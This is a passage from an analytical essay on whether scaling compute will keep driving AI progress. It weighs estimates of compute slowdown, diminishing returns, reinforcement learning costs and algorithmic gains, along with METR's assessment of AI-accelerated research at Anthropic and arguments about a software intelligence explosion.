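| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

The harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. A milestone that models reach before the slowdown isn't delayed at all. Time horizons have grown faster than most forecasters in Todd's scorecard expected, so the published dates may be too late even if the method is sound.

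The evidence for the method is thin. Whitfill and colleagues tested it by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation in time horizon within each group of results, or 95 per cent after they corrected for inefficient use of training data. But the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Accounting for this, as the last row of the table does, raises the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven, so a modest levelling-off matters as much as the slowdown in compute growth.

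*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with new statistical models and assesses how useful time horizons are as a measure of ability. METR's time horizons are based on 228 software tasks, so a four-year delay on its scale doesn't translate directly into a four-year delay in other fields, such as medical research.

### Whether better methods can fill the gap

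People who expect fast progress despite a compute slowdown reply that better methods can compensate. If compute grows fivefold a year and better methods triple what it can achieve, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If compute growth then falls to twofold, methods would have to contribute a factor of 7.5 each year to keep up. Human researchers alone seem unlikely to manage that, so the reply usually relies on AI doing much of the research.

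Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers whether AI systems could improve AI methods faster and faster without additional hardware. The main objection is that researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work, so a shortage of compute would slow even a huge number of AI researchers. The paper, which is presented as a rough research note, finds this objection unconvincing and argues that there is a good chance such a shortage would not prevent the acceleration.

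Whitfill and colleagues can't settle this dispute, because their main model assumes that progress in methods depends only on compute for experiments, which rules out such an acceleration. When they added human researchers and let OpenAI's staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent, instead of 50. A workforce of AI researchers could grow much faster than 1.6-fold a year. The dispute therefore depends on how far extra research effort can replace experiments, and a forecaster who thinks it can replace most of them should expect much shorter delays than those in the table.

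*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* gives a reason to doubt that better methods can replace compute growth for long. If a farm grows ten times more apples one year, ten times more oranges the next and ten times more pears the year after, it doesn't end up with a thousand times more fruit. Nesov thinks most gains in methods are like this because they apply to the models and tasks of their time, while improvements in price-performance accumulate over many years. If so, multiplying yearly gains in methods overstates what they can contribute over a decade, though they could still make up for a few years of slower compute growth.

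AI has progressed faster in mathematics than the compute forecasts suggested. Sevilla and Edelman discussed what AI might do by the end of the decade with a training run of 10^29 FLOP. Their boldest prediction was that it would have solved one famous problem in mathematics or physics, with some human guidance. According to Todd's scorecard, AI solved a comparable open problem in September 2026, when no known training run was close to 10^29 FLOP. This favours the view that better methods will compensate for slower compute growth, but finding a proof can also use a lot of inference compute, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from better methods.

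## The view that returns to scale are running out

Forecasters who expect compute growth to slow still trust the scaling curve. Others think each increase in compute now brings too little improvement, though they disagree about which gains are shrinking and why.

### The reported stall of late 2024

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's next large model, which became GPT-4.5, was improving on GPT-4 less than the company had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had long championed scaling, told Reuters that the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and that the field was back in an age of discovery, but he added that scaling "the right thing" mattered more than ever. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, which quotes him, describes a new dominant narrative that larger models were finished and inference compute would replace them, and calls that conclusion premature.

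Some of the doubts were about cost. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, asked whether developers would train models that cost hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, and said that at some point the scaling paradigm breaks down. Brown proposed letting models think for longer instead. In poker, 20 seconds of thought per hand had helped a program as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times as long.

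GPT-4.5, released in early 2025 and soon withdrawn, improved about as much as the scaling laws implied. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that scores in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics rose rapidly during 2025, though it also describes growing doubts about the benchmarks' reliability. From early 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster than before. The reports of diminishing returns reflected a real pause in the release of larger pretrained models, which many readers mistook for a decline in the returns to scale.

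Hardware may explain part of the pause, in which case that part would end when better chips arrive. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, treats the chips that run finished models as a limit on how large those models can be. It forecast the next step up in training scale for late 2026 or early 2027, and fairly quick growth in training compute until 2029–2031.

### Small models that beat large ones

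*On the Slow Death of Scaling*, a 2025 paper by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, argues more broadly that small models' wins over much larger ones are not flukes. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. Hooker also plots two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an investor's essay about the paper, the plot shows compact models consistently beating their larger predecessors. Hooker credits techniques that add little training compute, such as fine-tuning models on instructions and letting them reason step by step. Developers can also delete most of a trained network's parameters with little loss of performance, which makes Hooker doubt that the network needed so many.

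But a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its training compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while BLOOM was trained on only 366 billion. The table applies both fits of the Chinchilla formula to three of these models, as if they had all used the same text and tokenizer.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
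| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.88 | 1.93 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.95 | 2.02 |

BLOOM has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but used only about half the compute, and the two fits disagree about which should have the lower loss, so a small model beating BLOOM is not very surprising. Llama's win over Falcon is more impressive because Falcon used about five times the compute and should have the lower loss under either fit. Better data and methods must have more than made up the difference, and the two models came out only about seven months apart.

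Hooker is right, then, that training compute can't be used to rank models from different years. But the premise is narrower and concerns models trained with the same methods, among which the larger ones still tend to perform better. When Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, those with more training compute could generally handle longer tasks. The leaderboard trend can't test this, because it compares new small models with old large ones.

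Distillation, one of the techniques Hooker lists, also depends on large models. A small student model learns from text generated by a larger teacher model. Training the student takes little compute, but the teacher had to be trained first. Similarly, deleting parameters after training shows only that the finished model works without them. A smaller network might not have learned the same things from scratch.

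The argument is more damaging to regulation that relies on compute. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, had already asked whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute. An exemption for models trained with less than a fixed amount, such as the 10^26 FLOP that Anderljung and colleagues suggested, will cover increasingly capable models as methods improve, even if scaling works perfectly.

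Hooker's other main objection is that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, while results on actual tasks are "murky or inconsistent" and often come from too few models. Lourie and colleagues cite a literature survey that supports part of this. It found that published scaling laws are hard to reproduce and that those fitted to small models are unreliable. This is a good reason to widen the range of a forecast, but not to lower it. Someone who can't predict when a skill will appear also can't rule it out, and most forecasters' recent errors have been underestimates.

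In the paper, Hooker still recommends using compute for inference and for synthetic data made to suit the model, and also recommends working on better ways for people to use AI. Hooker has a commercial stake in the outcome, as do the heads of the large laboratories. Fortune (2026) reports that Adaption Labs, Hooker's $50 million start-up, is looking into methods that avoid the usual way of training neural networks.

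### The price of reinforcement learning

If scaling up pretraining stops improving models, further gains will have to come from reinforcement learning and inference. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning needs a very large amount of compute to deliver those gains. He began with two charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning model, o1. Both plotted scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, against compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, but a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent.

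Both sets of points lay close to a straight line, so over the measured range:

score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute raises the score by about 30 percentage points for inference and about half that for reinforcement learning. A later chart, which added the next model, o3, showed nearly the same rate for reinforcement learning, with the score rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Because the rate is half as high, a gain that takes k times as much compute for inference takes about k² times as much for reinforcement learning.

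| Gain | Increase in inference compute | Increase in reinforcement learning compute |
|---|---|---|
| The step from o1 to o3 | 3× | 10× |
| AIME score from 20 to 80 per cent | 100× | 10,000× |
| One GPT generation | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

The last row is the least secure. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Ord took an estimate from earlier research that matching such a jump needs about 1,000 times more inference compute, then squared it to get a million times more compute for reinforcement learning. Squaring magnifies any error, so if the true figure were 300, reinforcement learning would need only 90,000 times more. The slopes also come mostly from one test. Scores on it cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the straight lines must be the middle of S-shaped curves.

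Ord has a plausible explanation for why reinforcement learning improves models so little for the compute it uses. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may work through a long problem and receive a single score at the end. Ord estimates that a model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP from reinforcement learning as from pretraining.

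Reinforcement learning still looked inexpensive to scale up in 2025 because developers had started with so little of it. If it uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only 9 per cent. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord estimated that developers had increased reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training, and that another millionfold increase from Grok 4's level would take five years of the world's electricity. He thought one more inexpensive jump beyond GPT-5 was possible, but no more after that.

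Scaling inference compute improves performance faster, but developers pay for it every time someone uses the model. Ord found that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from letting them write about 30 times more before answering. This cost may matter less than it seems. If better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of a fixed workload by three quarters each year, as Genewein and colleagues' figures imply, they would offset a 30-fold increase in about two and a half years.

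Ord's ratio is a fair reading of the little that OpenAI had published. The essay also suggests that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence effectively. This assumes that reinforcement learning stays as inefficient as it was for o1 and o3, and that the growth of pretraining compute had stalled. But a better training method could produce more improvement from the same increase in compute. OpenAI's pretraining also began improving much faster within a few months, although the company hasn't published how much of that came from compute.

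### Diminishing returns were in the original claim

Scaling laws have shown diminishing returns from the start, as *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out, though sceptics often present logarithmic returns as a discovery that undermines scaling. In the 2020 fit by Kaplan and colleagues, the loss of a well-designed training run is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute. So ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Ord doesn't deny that such a curve can be useful, and his earlier Forethought essay, *The Scaling Paradox*, grants that scaling has clearly worked and brought very impressive gains.

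Logarithmic returns still give steady progress as long as compute keeps multiplying. They would count against the premise only if a tenfold increase in compute produced a smaller gain than the fitted curve predicts.

Benchmark points are a poor measure of whether that gain is worth its price. Suppose a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes the job in 12 per cent of attempts, while one that manages 99 per cent finishes in 82 per cent. The last few points can be worth more to a customer than all the earlier ones. So far customers have kept buying, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than superforecasters expected.

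### Stanford's AI100 panel on data and cost

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its November 2026 report credits scaling with the chief advances of the past five years. But according to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the report also finds that data and compute constraints on scaling are shifting the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) gives more of the reasoning: new, high-quality data is running short, and compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Hooker was one of the panel's 12 members, so the report isn't fully independent support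 for Hooker's paper.

The cost argument is about what companies will pay for. The panel writes that AI "is not yet paying its way" and sees no effect in macroeconomic data or company returns. That could persuade investors to stop investing, but it is no reason to think a larger model would fall short technically.

A shortage of data reduces the gains from added compute. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 2 trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest disclosed training sets. This takes 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Grok 4. The developer then increases compute tenfold, twice. The table shows how much the loss falls at each step if the training text grows along with the model, and if there is no more text to add.

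| Increase in compute | More text, 2022 constants | Same text, 2022 constants | More text, 2024 re-fit | Same text, 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tenfold | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Second tenfold | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

Under the 2022 constants, the developer immediately loses almost half the gain to the data shortage, while under the re-fit the shortage has little effect until the second step. The panel's concern is therefore sound, but its urgency depends on constants that researchers still dispute. Synthetic data and repeated text could also postpone the problem. A defender could point out that the scaling hypothesis only covers gains from compute "used with suitable data". That would defend the hypothesis, but it would not rescue a forecast whose dates assume that enough data will be available.

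The panel doesn't predict that AI will stall. It lists mathematics among the fields once thought beyond AI's reach that it is already transforming, and it expects the next five years to surprise people as much as the last five if the current pace continues. The panel expects reasoning to take over from scaling, but reasoning also uses a lot of compute, so on the broader definition of scaling the panel is describing a change in where developers use compute.

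### How the sceptics' predictions have fared

Predictions that AI would soon stop improving have a poor record, while narrower claims about particular methods have been more accurate or remain hard to check.

| Claim | Made in | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models larger than GPT-3 will be useful but no smarter | 2020 | Wrong. Models score 94 per cent on FrontierMath |
| Pretraining has hit a wall | Late 2024 | Wrong. OpenAI's loss has fallen faster in 2026 than in 2022–2025 |
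| Small models with better training can beat much larger ones | 2025 | Right for older large models, but no test of larger models trained the same way |
| Reinforcement learning has at most one cheap jump left | October 2025 | Unclear. Models kept improving, but developers often treat their training curves as confidential |

The mathematics results of 2026 are the hardest for sceptics to explain. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the proof spooked many in the industry. AI could not have memorised a proof that nobody had written down, and the result rules out a ceiling on reasoning at the level of a competent student.

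But success in mathematics doesn't refute Ord or Hooker. A developer could have achieved it by using the large amount of compute that Ord calculated reinforcement learning needs, by using a great deal of inference compute, or through the better methods that Hooker emphasises. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, because a computer can check formal proofs. A developer can therefore set a model any number of problems and mark the answers reliably. Most jobs offer nothing like that, so success in mathematics is weak evidence about them.

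The strongest remaining doubt is about how AI performs in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the two companies. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. At 80 per cent reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, were 111 and 114 times as long.

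If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, it would mean a delay of roughly three years, assuming time horizons double every seven months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, and staff may hand over harder and messier work as models improve, which would hold the measured horizon down. If the slower growth continues, benchmark scores could keep rising with compute while useful ability falls further behind the forecasts.

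## The view that better algorithms and data matter more than compute

Some researchers accept that more compute makes models better but attribute most recent progress to better algorithms and training data. If they are right, the scaling hypothesis could hold throughout the forecast period and still have little influence on the predicted date, which would depend mainly on how quickly developers improve their methods.

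### Frontier models that used little compute

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. If outside estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are right, some of the best models of 2026 were therefore trained with less than five times as much compute as GPT-4 and less than a fifth as much as Grok 4.

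Outsiders had guessed higher. For example, the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* put Anthropic's Mythos at around 10^27 FLOP, based on the company's overall supply of compute, but called the figure speculation. Kaplan said "most", so Mythos could be an exception.

Kaplan's figures count against inferring capability directly from training compute, but they don't show how much compute Anthropic needed in total. A developer can also use compute to have a large model write training text for a smaller one, and it needs compute for the many experiments required to find better methods. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

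### Estimating the contribution of better methods

An earlier study reached the opposite conclusion. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, researchers fitted a modified scaling law to more than 200 language models released since 2012. They found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms, and that algorithms' relative contribution had fallen. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-led the work, thought algorithms had kept improving at a roughly constant rate while compute grew substantially. They also found that the pretraining compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of about three each year.

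Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a faster rate. Epoch AI summarises the result as needing about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, which makes long trends hard to measure, so the researchers built a statistical model that puts many benchmarks and AI models on one scale, including AI models that were never tested on the same benchmark. They then combined the scores with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute.

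*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a still higher yearly gain of 16- to 60-fold. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes later training stages.

To turn these rates into shares of progress, let a be the factor by which better methods raise efficiency each year, and c the factor by which training compute grows. Effective compute then grows by a factor of a × c each year, and the share from methods is ln a / (ln a + ln c).

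| Yearly gain from methods | Share from methods if compute grows 5× a year | Share from methods if compute grows 2× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 41% | 61% |
| 6× | 53% | 72% |
| 16× | 63% | 80% |
| 60× | 72% | 86% |

When compute grows fivefold, as it has across the industry, a sixfold gain from better methods contributes nearly the same amount as the added compute. Methods clearly contribute more only at a developer whose training compute grew more slowly, as Kaplan's figures suggest Anthropic's did.

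The highest estimate probably exaggerates how much the best methods improved. It comes from a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, so it measures how little compute developers need to match an existing model. A commenter on the post objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drive the result, since their developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could easily match them with far less. The estimate is still useful for predicting how fast a capability will spread.

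In all such estimates, it is also hard to separate the contribution of better methods from that of scale, because developers with better methods tend to train larger models. Parker Whitfill wrote in a 2025 note that correcting for this might cut the earlier study's estimate of the total gain by about a factor of ten.

### Data or model design

"Better methods" includes both how a developer builds and trains a model and what text it trains on. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two experimentally. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages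 that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to much larger collections that developers had filtered with trained classifiers.

Patel and Han compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because pretraining loss isn't comparable across models trained on different text. At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the six years, and better model recipes gave 3.7. The two improvements hardly interacted, so newer text helped old recipes about as much as new ones. Summing separate effects for data and recipes explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

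The two gains multiply to about 44-fold, or slightly less than twofold a year. At Ho and colleagues' rate of sixfold a year, developers would achieve the same gain in just over two years. Part of the difference between the rates must come from what the experiment leaves out, including reinforcement learning and anything companies kept secret. The experiment's small scale may also matter, though in different ways for data and for models.

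Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text crowds out good text, whereas a large one can absorb nearly everything. Filtering also leaves less text, and a developer who has to repeat it dozens of times may do worse than one with a larger, messier collection. They also think the experiment undervalues model design, whose main contribution was to make larger training runs possible. A change that keeps a huge run stable may bring no measurable gain at 10^19 FLOP, but the developer couldn't use 10^26 FLOP without it.

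If data is the main source of gains, a shortage of new text would slow progress in methods and reduce the benefit of more compute. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can replace new text. They say their result is also compatible with faster progress, since automated researchers could easily test many ways of filtering text.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, the evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed staff surveys and data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did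 not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and an estimate of only 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. The public can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

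METR's finding is about the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, not all of that progress. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods multiply its effect by six, so effective compute grows 30-fold. If the capability index rises by the same amount for every tenfold increase in effective compute, doubling the index's pace requires effective compute to grow 900-fold a year. If training compute still grows fivefold, methods must contribute a factor of 180. Compute then explains none of the acceleration but still accounts for about a quarter of the progress, down from nearly half.

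The same arithmetic explains why Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers a very large effect on individual researchers. In the example, the growth rate of the gains from methods has to rise 2.9-fold to double overall progress (ln 180 / ln 6). Cotra estimates 2.5- to 3-fold, or 2- to 3-fold after allowing for uncertainty about AI's contribution. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If progress in methods is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute, labour must speed up by the square of the 2- to 3-fold estimate, or 4- to 9-fold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported a speedup of about twelvefold.

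But the square root also shows where compute comes back in. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, while a company's experiments may use much more compute than its final training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

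progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

In the simplest case, where labour and experiment compute both rise by the same factor above their old trends, labour supplies 55 per cent of the resulting acceleration. Multiplying that by the 80 per cent that METR attributes to AI gives AI a 44 per cent share. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share falls below half.

This is a good objection to the 80 per cent figure, though it holds only if Anthropic followed the incentive. The disagreement is also partly about how to divide the credit. If Anthropic bought more compute for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, the extra progress needed both, and no formula can determine which one caused it. Forecasters mainly need to know what would happen if experiment compute stopped growing. On Tadepalli's model, progress would slow considerably even if training compute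 had played little part in the acceleration.

### Gains that exist only at scale

The most serious challenge to this view is that many apparent improvements in algorithms may depend on growing compute for their effect. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the gains that earlier research had attributed to better methods. They began by removing modern features one at a time from a small, 3.6-million-parameter transformer and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

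The savings from individual changes also didn't multiply when the changes were combined. Multiplying them implied that the researchers' modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the older architecture that transformers replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9. The researchers compare testing one change at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than in the original Model T because the other parts don't fit it, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates how much each contributed.

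Next they trained each architecture at several sizes, with up to 29 million parameters. After subtracting an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss, they fitted a power law:

L − 1.9 = k / C^a

The loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^(-a), where C is training compute. The exponent a was about 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A larger exponent means that loss falls faster as compute grows, so the transformer's advantage widens. Reducing the loss above the floor from 3.4 to 2.5 takes (3.4/2.5)^(1/a) times the compute, which is about 27 times for the transformer and 98 times for the LSTM. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows by a factor of 3.6, from 7.9 to about 29, even though neither architecture changes. Extrapolating the curves to the compute that developers were using in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77.

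The rebalancing of parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed also helps more at larger scales. Kaplan and colleagues' older advice gives nearly the same loss at around 10^20 FLOP, but above that it trains models on too little text. The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted gave about the same gain at every scale, a combined factor of only about 2.5.

The 2025 version of the paper put the total gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold, given the actual growth in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares this with a gain of only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The table separates the two totals, using the 846-fold gain from the transformer and the nearly tenfold gain from rebalancing.

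| | Compute grows as it did | Compute stays at 10^18 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer and rebalancing | About 8,500× | About 60× |
| Other improvements | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| Total gain, 2017–2025 | 21,400× | 155× |
| Time for efficiency to double | About 7 months | About 13 months |

Both columns contain the same inventions. Their totals differ by a factor of about 140 because the first column shows the inventions' effect at 2025 levels of compute, where an LSTM would be extremely inefficient. Holding compute fixed removes half the progress on a logarithmic scale. The remaining half comes almost entirely from the transformer, so a 13-month doubling time makes that progress look steadier than it was.

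The exact figures are uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from tiny models across many orders of magnitude, and a small change in either exponent changes the result a lot. The 2025 version gave a total of 6,930-fold for 2012–2023, while a 2026 revision accounts for only 3,360-fold between 2017 and 2023. Researchers have also spent much more effort on tuning transformers than on tuning LSTMs at scale, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The experiments did not cover training data.

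Forethought gives reasons to think that scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues found. Their paper credited sparse models with a constant twofold gain, but two other studies find that the gain grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. Forethought also thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before a developer can reward success, though no one has measured this cleanly.

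Scale can also reduce the benefit of better data. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering data helps less as compute grows, until it's best not to filter at all. That supports Patel and Han's doubt about whether their 12-fold gain from data would carry over to a frontier model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that most progress in software might come from better data, and that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a few changes whose benefits depend on scale. It notes that earlier research mostly accounted for neither possibility.

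The objection that algorithmic gains depend on compute is much stronger for the years up to 2023 than for 2026. The gains from a scale-dependent algorithm grow only if compute grows, and some of Anthropic's frontier models used less than five times GPT-4's compute. According to the fitted exponents, a fivefold increase would make a transformer's advantage over an LSTM less than twice as large. That can't explain the difference between GPT-4 and a Claude model of 2026. Something else must have improved, most likely including reinforcement learning, data and what Anthropic's researchers learned from their experiments.

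DeepSeek is an earlier example of a developer doing well with limited compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company trained despite US export controls. The final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s, or about 12 days on a cluster of 10,000. But one efficient run doesn't show that DeepSeek could have found its methods without larger experiments, or without learning from models that other companies had already scaled up.

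### When compute stops growing but AI improves AI

The dispute matters most for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research while compute stays fixed. In a software intelligence explosion, better methods produce more capable AI researchers, who find still better methods. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns to research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. These years are measured at the recent rate of progress, which includes gains from both compute and software, although the explosion would come from software alone.

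A simple model shows how scale-dependence could prevent an intelligence explosion. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research doubles the efficiency of methods r times. If hardware is fixed, and more efficient methods let a company run proportionally more AI researchers, each doubling of research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With r at 1.5, each takes about 0.7 times as long, so progress keeps accelerating. But suppose a forecaster estimated that value from years in which compute was growing, and half the measured gains would not have occurred without that growth. The right value for fixed compute is then 0.75, so each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long as the last and there is no explosion.

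Whether a forecaster should halve the estimate depends on where it came from. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in November 2026 that the effect of scale-dependence on these forecasts depends on how companies measure their progress. Gundlach and colleagues' results show how large the difference can be. They imagined a developer that trains ever larger sparse transformers but discovers nothing new. Its measured efficiency grows about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but doesn't grow when compared with an ordinary transformer, because it is twice as efficient as the transformer every year.

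Suppose a company reports that its methods become three times as efficient each year. If it always compares them with an LSTM, growth in compute could account for a factor of 1.63, leaving only about 1.8 for new discoveries. If it instead compares each new method with last year's, training both with the same compute, the existing advantage over the LSTM cancels out and the threefold gain reflects new discoveries. Forecasters need to correct this second figure much less. It still depends somewhat on compute, because the gains from this year's discoveries might have been too small to notice in last year's smaller experiments.

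That last point is part of Forethought's case that scale-dependence could make a software intelligence explosion either less or more likely. It's less likely if the future resembles the past, because progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought. But the past is a poor guide if each new scale of compute makes new improvements available. Someone who had tested transformers only on tiny models would have seen a modest gain and missed their importance. Automated researchers who start work after training runs have reached 10^32 FLOP might find many improvements that have no visible effect at 10^27.

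Forethought considers the matter uncertain. Measurements from tiny models support the argument for slower progress, while the argument for faster progress relies on analogies, such as the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do things no other primate's can. The argument for slower progress should probably carry more weight if compute stops growing soon. If compute grows for another decade before AI takes over the research, the measurements will be much less relevant.

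The answer also affects how well a limit on training runs would work. One proposed international agreement would cap them at 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban some research into algorithms, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After ten years at that rate, a run at the cap would match one of about 6 × 10^28 FLOP using the original methods. If efficiency instead doubled every 13 months, it would match one of about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, a hundredth as much, so the case for banning research would be weaker. If governments let training runs grow while trying to hold back algorithms, scale-dependence would make this harder, because larger runs make good algorithms easier to recognise.

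## What the laboratories' own training measurements show

For years, outsiders mostly had to guess whether pretraining was still improving and whether lower loss made a model more capable, because the leading developers kept their losses secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic replied with its own curve twelve days later. Both companies plotted loss against time instead of compute, which limits what anyone can conclude about scaling.

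### Prediction as compression

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as part of an argument about where AI models' abilities come from. Pachocki thinks the many techniques in modern AI, each aimed at a particular ability, mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simpler process, which is training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data.

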